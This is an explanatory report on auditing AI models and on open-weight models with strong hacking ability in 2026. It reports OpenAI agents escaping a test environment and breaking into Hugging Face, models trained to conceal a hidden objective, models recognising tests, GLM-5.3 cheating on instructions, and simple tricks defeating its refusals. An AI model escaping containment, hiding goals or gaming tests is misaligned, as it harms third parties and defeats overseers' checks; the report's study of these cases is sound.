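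Finding software flaws is now easier than confirming and fixing them. In June 2026 the security company Trail of Bits began checking important open-source software with OpenAI's models. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in the first week, and 64 proposed fixes. The Hacker News' *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.5* (2026) lists a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for auditing their code by hand. But volunteers have to weed out convincing false alarms and fix the real flaws, and OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that finding flaws doesn't by itself protect users.

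A made-up example shows how much repair matters. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws. Attackers reading by hand can find 5% of them, and defenders have already fixed 10%. If the two searches are independent, the number of flaws open to attack is

100 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.10) = 4.5

Now suppose AI lets attackers find 50%. To keep the number at 4.5, defenders must fix a share *q* such that

100 × 0.50 × (1 − *q*) = 4.5

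which gives *q* = 0.91. Defenders have to go from fixing a tenth of the flaws to fixing nine-tenths just to stay where they were. The real task is probably a little easier, because two people using similar models will tend to find the same flaws, and the defender can search first. Old flaws also run out eventually. AI code-reading therefore strengthens the many-eyes argument for software with active maintainers and automatic updates. For neglected software, it mainly helps attackers.

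### Why a model's code says little

Researchers could find Heartbleed by reading the source code because the mistake was in a particular line, but most of a language model's faults can't be traced to a line of code. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. All 56 started from the same open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the same program can run them all, so reading that program would not reveal which model has which behaviour.

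While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google similarly told legislators that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, "than direct access to source code". Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this claim unsubstantiated. Google was mostly right about the code alone, but that doesn't mean an auditor needs only inputs and outputs.

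An auditor with a model's weights can do several things that a customer can't. The auditor can record and study activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. The auditor can also retrain the model to bring out abilities that its safeguards suppress. Finally, training uses derivatives to adjust the weights, and an auditor can use them to adjust the input instead until a harmful answer becomes more likely. This usually finds failures much faster than guessing.

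| Access | What the auditor gets | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test questions and attempts to get round safeguards |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each word | Attacks guided by that information |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any analysis, but not to copy the weights | Derivative-based attacks, study of activations, retraining |
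| White-box | The weights themselves | The same, and making copies |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and internal test results | Tracing a fault to its cause, and testing what the developer didn't |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can mislead because testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Outside-the-box access helps because an auditor who knows what the developer tested can look elsewhere. They propose letting auditors work through a special interface or in a secure room, so that nobody outside the company gets a copy. This form of structured access addresses most of the security objection to showing outsiders a model's internals.

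*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the necessary minimum because it works on systems of any design and shows how the actual system behaves. An auditor who has only the code or a description of the training can't be sure of either. This position is fairly compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, who want auditors to have other kinds of access in addition to querying the model.

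Auditors often get less access than either paper recommends. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outside access is often black-box only and depends on the developer's discretion. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes what happened after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven agreed questions to answer. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

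### Anthropic's search for a planted objective

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective in a model. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about "reward models", the programs that score an AI model's answers during training. The documents described 52 supposed quirks of these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained Claude to produce answers that such a reward model would score highly, and to conceal that it was doing so. This one objective gave the model dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in unsuitable recipes and adding the populations of countries in brackets.

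Four teams investigated a model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model text and read its replies, and did not find it.

This is the best-known evidence that deeper access helps, but it comes from only four teams, and the losing team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The winners also had two advantages at once. One of them, access to the training data, was a very large advantage because the data included documents that more or less explained the answer, and an auditor could have made good progress by searching it for "chocolate".

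Later repetitions suggest that auditors owed much of their success to the training data. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic's researchers gave the same problem to AI agents with chat, a search engine for the training data, and tools for interpretability, the study of how a model's internal numbers produce its behaviour. A single agent solved it 13% of the time, and many agents pooling their findings solved it 42% of the time. The interpretability tools and the data search were both key. But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the earlier interpretability tools had worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. Without the data, auditors with those tools solved the problem less than 3% of the time.

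Black-box methods have done badly on this type of model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the auditing game model from Llama 3.3 70B and published the weights and data. Before the last stage of training, they could get the model to reveal its objective by using clever interview questions or having it write the user's side of the conversation. After they trained it not to reveal the objective, these methods almost never worked. They found a pattern in its activations that appeared whenever it exploited one of the quirks, but they couldn't say whether an auditor who didn't already know the answer would have understood the pattern.

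### Reading activations as text

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are a newer tool that turns activations into ordinary sentences. Anthropic makes two extra copies of a model. One copy receives an activation *h* from the original and writes a description of it. The other uses only that description to produce a reconstruction, *ĥ*. Training rewards the pair for making *ĥ* close to *h*, on the theory that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must contain the information in it.

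Auditors who used this tool without access to the training data found the planted objective 12% to 15% of the time. That is at least four times the success rate without the tool, but they still failed in more than five of every six attempts.

The tool also raised doubts about ordinary black-box tests. In one test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the tool's descriptions showed signs in 16% of cases that Claude had recognised the test, though it never said so in its visible text. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations. If those descriptions are right, a model's good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use, and an outsider who sees only the replies cannot tell whether it does. For someone who wants reassurance, this is a better reason to ask for access to the model's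 internals than anything in the source code.

But the descriptions may be wrong. Anthropic found that they sometimes mention details that aren't in the conversation, such as a white jacket. An auditor can catch that by checking the conversation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that false statements about a model's reasoning are much harder to catch, and that the tool is meant for cases where nobody knows the truth. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found a flaw in the scoring. Replacing a specific claim in a description with a false one often left *ĥ* unchanged, so training didn't penalize such errors. In one released system, the reconstruction depended on as few as 2% of the specific claims. The other 98% could still be true, but a good score was no evidence of that.

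Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tried such tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's open-weight model Gemma misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, answering that a function returned numbers from 2 to 9 when it returned numbers from 2 to 11. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", caused the mistake. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

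They then asked an AI model to predict whether changes like this would alter another model's behaviour. The predictor sometimes saw only the conversation and sometimes could also use one of three tools for reading activations, including a natural language autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. The researchers had found the cause by editing the prompt and counting the results, which requires only black-box access.

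### Which kind of access wins

The AuditBench models allow a broader comparison, because researchers can give an AI auditor different tools and run it many times. Sheshadri and colleagues let the auditor make ten guesses about each model and counted a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools were black-box tools in which a second model wrote many varied prompts. One of them gave the audited model raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format, and raised the success rate to 58%.

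Tools that used the models' internals did worse than black-box tools, and how much they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour. On the easiest models, they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they made the auditor slightly worse, partly because it wasted time on false leads. Chat alone exposed one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts, while a tool that sorted the model's activations into recognisable topics exposed it in 8, and the best black-box tools exposed it in 15.

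This result weakens the case for access to the weights less than it seems to, for two reasons. First, the winning "black-box" tools need more access than most outsiders have, because ordinary chat products usually don't let customers remove the chat format or write the beginning of the model's answer. Second, the model showed all the behaviours if someone asked the right question, and a fault that appears only in response to a secret phrase would be much harder to find by asking questions.

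Goyal and colleagues trained small programs to audit models, varying the programs' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the model they could access. For measuring whether a model treated two groups of people differently, more queries and larger auditors helped more than deeper access. For detecting a developer who substituted the model's answer to a different input, access to the internals was decisive. For detecting lies by language models, most of the benefit came from access to a single internal layer. The first two experiments used tiny models, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for large ones. But the results suggest that a regulator should decide what to look for before arguing about access.

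Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors with this access still misjudged most of the models. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest developer can hide some faults so well that no practical inspection will find them.

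*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what the model is trying to achieve as well as what it does. That may be true, but current interpretability tools can't fully establish alignment either. Inspection can reveal a fault that gives people good reason for alarm, but finding no fault should reassure them much less.

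### X's recommendation code

Code tells outsiders more when people have written their decisions into it. Elon Musk had called for Twitter to publish the code that chooses which posts people see, and after buying the company he published much of it on 31 March 2023. For each reader, the system collected about 1,500 candidate posts. A neural network with 48 million weights then predicted how likely the reader was to respond to each post in various ways. The system multiplied each probability by a fixed value and added up the results:

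score = Σ (value of response × predicted probability of response)

The company published the values in April. A like counted for 0.5, a repost for 1, a reply for 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with for 75. A report counted for −369. Suppose a reader has a 10% chance of liking one post and no chance of replying to it. That post scores 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. A second post, with a 2% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, scores 0.01 + 0.27 = 0.28, so the post that starts an argument outranks the one that people like. Users had suspected for years that the ranking worked this way, and the published values let them check.

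Readers also found code that labelled posts according to whether the author was Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. The company said it used the labels only to collect statistics, and soon deleted them. Outsiders couldn't check this claim, because the release left out the trained network, users' data and much of the code for handling abuse and advertising. They could study the formula but not reproduce anyone's feed. The company, which became X that July, then rarely updated the public version, so readers couldn't tell how long it remained accurate.

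There was some sign of harm. A public catalogue of software flaws soon listed a weakness in the code that let groups of accounts reduce someone's visibility by blocking or reporting them together. According to the entry, attackers had already used it. But people had organised such campaigns before, so at most they learned from the code more precisely what worked.

In January 2026 X published the code for a replacement that ranks posts with a Transformer based on its Grok language model. The new system still multiplies probabilities by values, but this time X left the values out of the release, citing security. X had also removed nearly all the hand-written ranking rules. Publishing a recommendation system's code reveals less as the system relies more on a neural network.

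### The Claude Code leak

Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, a harness that lets the Claude models read files and run commands on a user's computer. Companies normally scramble such code before distributing it. According to *Inside Claude Code*, version 2.1.88, released at the end of March 2026, included a file that let anyone reverse the scrambling. Chaofan Shou, an intern at another company, noticed the file and published the unscrambled code. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that days earlier Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 other files open to the public, including a draft announcement of a powerful new model.

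*Undercover mode, decoy tools, and a 3,167-line function* describes what a developer who uses Claude Code every day found in an afternoon of reading its source. The roughly 1,700 files included an unreleased mode in which Claude would work more independently, fake tools meant to spoil the data of competitors who trained their own models on Claude's outputs, and a feature that hid that an AI had written a piece of code. Nobody could have learned all this by testing the model, and people who worry about undisclosed AI writing had good reason to want to know about the last feature.

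The leak didn't include Claude's weights, training data or training recipe, so readers could learn almost nothing from it about how capable Claude was or how close Anthropic was to AGI.

VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* warned that attackers could now design files to trick Claude Code into running commands or sending out private data. People did find that one of its safety checks failed when someone chained together about 50 commands. Criminals also offered malware disguised as copies of the leaked code, but that harm came more from the publicity than from anything in the source. An attack on axios, a software package that Claude Code used, happened hours before the leak, so the leak can't have caused it. Anthropic asked GitHub to remove more than 8,100 copies of the code, but many people had already read it.

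## Open models with strong hacking ability, 2026

On 7 April 2026, about a week after the Claude Code leak, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to put it on general sale. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is working code that takes advantage of a flaw in someone else's program. Earlier disputes about openness had mostly been about expected dangers. By the summer of 2026, companies that withheld their models and companies that published them both acknowledged that the best models could help people break into computers, but they disagreed about who should have those models and how soon.

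### Vetted partners and the June order

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview only with vetted partners, through Project Glasswing. It reasoned that other developers would soon have similar models, so trusted defenders should get a head start. Fasano and colleagues report that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Anthropic had much better evidence of what its model could do than OpenAI had in 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-2's weights and had to guess how people might misuse the model.

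A head start helps only if people install the fixes. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) expected attackers to exploit more of the known flaws that organisations hadn't patched, because Mythos would shorten the time between finding a flaw and using it.

Anthropic launched another model, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national's access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Hürriyet Daily News reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and those working at Anthropic. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to make sure it complied. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

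The government cited national security but didn't publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Export controls usually restrict the transfer of sensitive technology, but Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stretched them to cover merely using a model. This made structured access a less attractive way to serve customers abroad.

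The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The government had shown that it could shut down a closed model within hours, but it could not do the same to GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released for public download on 16 June, four days after the order.

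### How good GLM-5.2 was

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at working independently, at about half the running cost. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the model on its own servers and concluded in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but far behind the best closed models at hacking.

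Much of CAISI's evidence came from ExploitBench, a test built on 41 real flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, a model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones the model reaches, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code on the target. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

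Impressions of the model may have varied because how it compared with Opus 4.8 depended on the test. On GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. A model can do well on a public test partly because its developer trained it on similar questions, so the private test is the better guide to how far behind GLM-5.2 was.

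These figures overstate the gap for criminals, because a weaker model that complies can be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that refuses. CAISI tested the closed models with some of their safeguards switched off, while paying customers got versions with the safeguards on. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to build exploits in ten ExploitBench tasks.

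The security researcher Joshua Saxe thought secrecy was the larger advantage for attackers. Hacking with a closed model leaves a record on the developer's servers, where investigators can later read the attacker's methods, goals and targets. Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that an attacker could now run a capable model privately on eight specialised chips and easily retrain it to agree to anything. He expected criminals to start renting such models to one another, as they already did with malware and stolen passwords. Meanwhile, the United States was keeping its best model from defenders, even though it ran under constant supervision. Saxe wanted defenders to get wide access to the strongest closed models, even if attackers sometimes got in too.

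This is a strong argument against restricting closed models so tightly that few defenders can use them, but it is weaker as a forecast. One of Saxe's readers wondered why criminals hadn't already started using DeepSeek's V4 models, which were open and quite capable, and guessed that such large models were still hard to run. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted that researchers could find many of the same flaws without Mythos or anything like it.

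### What a gap of months is worth

If closed models are ahead, defenders who can use them have some time to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tries to measure how much time. It uses the same tests for GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and earlier closed models, then compares each open model's release date with that of the closed model it matched.

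One set of tests had 70 short tasks in areas such as web attacks and cryptography. Eighteen needed only a general technical background, and eight needed at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

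Together these results put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI considered the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also hadn't tuned its software to get the most out of the open models, so the true gap may be a little smaller.

CAISI also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be on par with Opus 4.6's, so the two institutes largely agree. An open model can be only four months behind closed models and still be "significantly less capable" when closed models are improving quickly. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded.

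How much time a defender really gets depends on more than the gap between models. Let *G* be the gap, *a* the time a defender waits for access to the closed model, and *r* the time needed to find, repair and install fixes for the flaws it reveals. The time left over is

*T* = *G* − *a* − *r*

Suppose *r* is 90 days, the same as Project Zero's disclosure deadline. If the gap is four months, or about 120 days, a defender with immediate access finishes with 30 days to spare, while one who waits 60 days for access finishes 30 days late. If the gap is seven months, or about 210 days, they finish with 120 and 60 days to spare, respectively.

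Withholding a model from attackers therefore also takes time from every defender who isn't a partner. The harm is smaller when a partner maintains the software, because everyone who uses it can then install the partner's patch. It is greater for software that no partner examines. Defenders who relied on Anthropic's newest models lost 19 days to the June order, although they could still use other models, such as GPT-5.5.

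Low prices also help attackers catch up. AISI estimated that one long run against the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 71 runs of V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help a great deal if the model occasionally gets through, but little if it gets stuck at the same place every time.

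### Kimi K3 and the value of repeated attempts

Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it together before the planned release. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven of ten for the two strongest models that had previously completed it. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

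If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of nine will succeed is

1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 61%

Nine attempts with Kimi K3 would then be about as good as one attempt with a leading closed model. However, the 10% figure is very uncertain because it rests on a single success in ten attempts. The simulated network also had no defenders. On a real network, each of the eight or nine failures might set off an alarm.

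Kimi K3 was much weaker at building exploits. It scored 32% on ExploitBench but did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. A newsletter article about Z.ai's next model, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, cited this as a sign that people were more alarmed than the evidence justified. That was a fair reading of Kimi K3's results, but a poor basis for judging the model that followed a month later.

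### The July letter for open models

Kimi K3 also worried American companies for commercial reasons. In July Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, led a public letter in support of open models, and other executives hurried to join. Anthropic had not signed by 4 August, according to the Fortune opinion article *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China* (Shao and Graylin, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had never sought a ban on open models.

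Shao and Graylin were unconvinced, writing that Anthropic had shifted from complaining about stolen intellectual property to raising safety concerns. They thought the only reason to ban open models might be to limit competition, because cheap models threaten companies that charge more for better ones. A ban would also hurt American companies, since foreign competitors could keep using the cheap models. But someone can consistently oppose a ban and object to publishing a particular model that helps people break into computers, which is the reason Anthropic had given for restricting its own model.

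Companies on both sides of the argument had money at stake. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* observed that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, at valuations that depended on the best AI remaining scarce and lucrative. Five Chinese open-weight models held the top places on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent models. Nvidia was expanding its own family of open models, hoping to increase demand for its chips.

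The Chinese developers also had commercial reasons to release their models. Shao and Graylin explain that publishing weights lets them use overseas cloud companies' hardware instead of buying their own, and gets outside researchers to help improve the models. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January at a valuation of $7 billion. By mid-July, CAISI notes, the company was worth $65 billion, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million. That valuation gives it good reason to keep releasing models that attract attention.

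Each company took the position that suited its business, though that doesn't make any of the arguments wrong. Tests by government institutes are more informative than the list of companies that signed the letter.

In mid-August, the Trump administration still appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. A ban could have stopped law-abiding American companies from using GLM-5.2, including for defence, but criminals abroad would have kept their copies.

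### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Supporters of openness found an unexpected example in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents had escaped from ExploitGym, a set of exercises in building exploits. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2, an open model.

The refusals occurred because someone investigating a break-in has to ask questions that an attacker could also ask, such as what a piece of malicious code does, how it got past a defence and what it might do next. The model cannot reliably tell the two apart. A downloaded model also lets a victim examine passwords and private files from the break-in without sending them to another company. In this case, that company might have been OpenAI, whose agents had caused the damage.

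This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model they control. GLM-5.2 was also well behind the best closed models, so defenders don't always need the strongest one. The example is weaker evidence on whether developers should publish models that are better at attacking. A closed developer could solve much of the problem by approving security teams in advance, and OpenAI had already made a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for security work. But approval takes time, and a company in the middle of a break-in may not be able to wait.

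Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had an interest in telling this story. OpenAI had the opposite interest, and the intrusion embarrassed it further because its model had attacked someone even though the weights were private. According to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), Anthropic and independent researchers reported other agents that had escaped their tests that summer. Withholding weights prevents strangers from running a model, but it doesn't protect against the developer's own mistakes.

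### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks, saying the model had become so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it needed more safety testing. Developers of open models rarely say this about their own products.

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights and the same design as GLM-5.2. Z.ai made it by training the older model further on a larger and more varied set of practice tasks. The company deliberately rewarded it for finding flaws. Its skill at exploiting them grew faster than Z.ai expected, according to documentation quoted in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Anyone with enough computing power, data and skill might therefore get a similar improvement from a model that is already public, which makes a gap of several months look less secure.

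Z.ai reported the highest score of any model it tested on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws in source code. GLM-5.3 got 84.5%, compared with 83.8% for an Anthropic model and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. (Accounts disagree about whether the Anthropic model was Mythos 5 or Fable 5.) Differences that small mean little. The larger change was on ExploitBench:

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Tester |
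|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | UK AISI / CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 76.5% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0% | Z.ai |

Testers used different set-ups, so small differences between rows may not be real. For example, Z.ai measured GLM-5.2 at 24.4%, three points above CAISI's first figure. Even so, GLM-5.3 had clearly come close to the model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April, but was still far behind the newest closed models.

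During the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled settings. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names six security teams that helped test it, including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, along with researchers from two Chinese universities. They reported 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) adds that 1,097 of these were medium or high severity and that some were about 40 years old.

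The reliability of a large count like this depends on how well the findings were checked. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that when CyberGym's creators ran AI models on real software, 759 crashes yielded nine confirmed new flaws, or about 1%. Z.ai's partners reportedly verified their findings, which would make the total much more impressive.

Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai presented its release as a challenge to the restrictions on Mythos. The company argued that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software should have strong tools too. It also described its safeguards: software to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's activity, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training goes with the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model.

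Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in doesn't make his warning false, but it weakens any claim by OpenAI that keeping weights private guarantees safety.

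Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. The licence lets people run the model, retrain it and use it commercially. Companies with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before offering it to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). This condition applies to the largest technology companies, which are among the least likely to use the model for crime, and criminals would ignore the licence anyway. Hardware is a more effective barrier. Even a reduced version needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to KIberblick. That rules out nearly all home computers, but an organised gang could still get the hardware.

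Two weeks of testing can reveal serious problems, but it isn't long enough to fix thousands of flaws. CERT's deadline for a single flaw is 45 days. GLM-5.3's weights were published 143 days after Mythos Preview was announced, so a Glasswing partner that needed 90 days for repairs would have finished with 53 days to spare. A team that waited for Fable 5 had it for only 61 days before the weights were published, three in June and 58 from 1 July, and would not have finished the same repairs in time.

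### What outsiders found after the release

CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Twelve days later, Fasano and colleagues compared it with Mythos Preview. They ran ExploitBench's 41 tasks ten times each and counted only complete exploits. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of the 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On another test, with 100 tasks from real open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program's execution in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had never done so.

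The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview could be due to chance. Their success rates on ExploitBench are low, at about 12% and 14%, but an attacker can keep trying and needs only one working exploit. In a less formal exercise, one of the researchers had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

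Safeguards did little to stop this. In Anthropic's simulated attacks, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk, who usually recommends running models on one's own machine, put the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether at about $1,200. He likes that nobody can take such models away, but observed that this is also the problem here.

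Anthropic was assessing a competitor and defending its own decision to restrict Mythos, so it had two reasons to emphasise the danger. But it also wrote that GLM-5.3 could help defenders, and other testers broadly supported its findings on the model's ability. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI safety institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits. The security company Irregular saw it carry out multi-stage attacks. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular also caught it breaking instructions to get correct answers. Scores from tests that don't check for cheating may therefore be too high.

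Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave a more modest estimate. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combined several hacking tests into one index and found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. That would be early 2026, before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may be unusually good at building exploits, the skill Anthropic chose to test, and more ordinary at other hacking tasks. Closed models had meanwhile kept improving. In July, the best of them gained full control in about half of the ExploitBench tasks, roughly four times GLM-5.3's rate in Anthropic's test, although the two set-ups weren't identical.

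The marginal-risk case against publishing GLM-5.3 was stronger than for any earlier open model, because it gave criminals something they did not already have. They could already download Kimi K3, but it had never completed an exploit on this test. They couldn't easily use Mythos Preview, and Anthropic and OpenAI required organisations to register before using their strongest models for such work.

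Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, observed on 6 October that no one had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. He concluded that this weakened the case for prohibiting open models (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*), though in August he had called the model a step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of strong hacking abilities (traeai).

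His observation is some evidence, because several people had predicted rapid harm. But five or six weeks is a short time in which to plan an attack, carry it out and have investigators trace it to a particular model. Saxe's point about privacy also applies here. When someone attacks with a closed model, its developer may notice and publish a report. The developer of GLM-5.3 can't see attacks that people run with it on private machines, so the public evidence would probably understate misuse even if it were common. There was already some misuse of open AI tools in general. In August, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

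### Weaknesses in cryptography

By December, the argument about dangerous abilities also covered the discoveries that models made. OpenAI and Anthropic had used AI to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank payments, messages and software updates secure, and had told the US government about them. The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause this research and to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

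The companies responded on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they didn't announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Outsiders can't check that claim without the details the companies are withholding.

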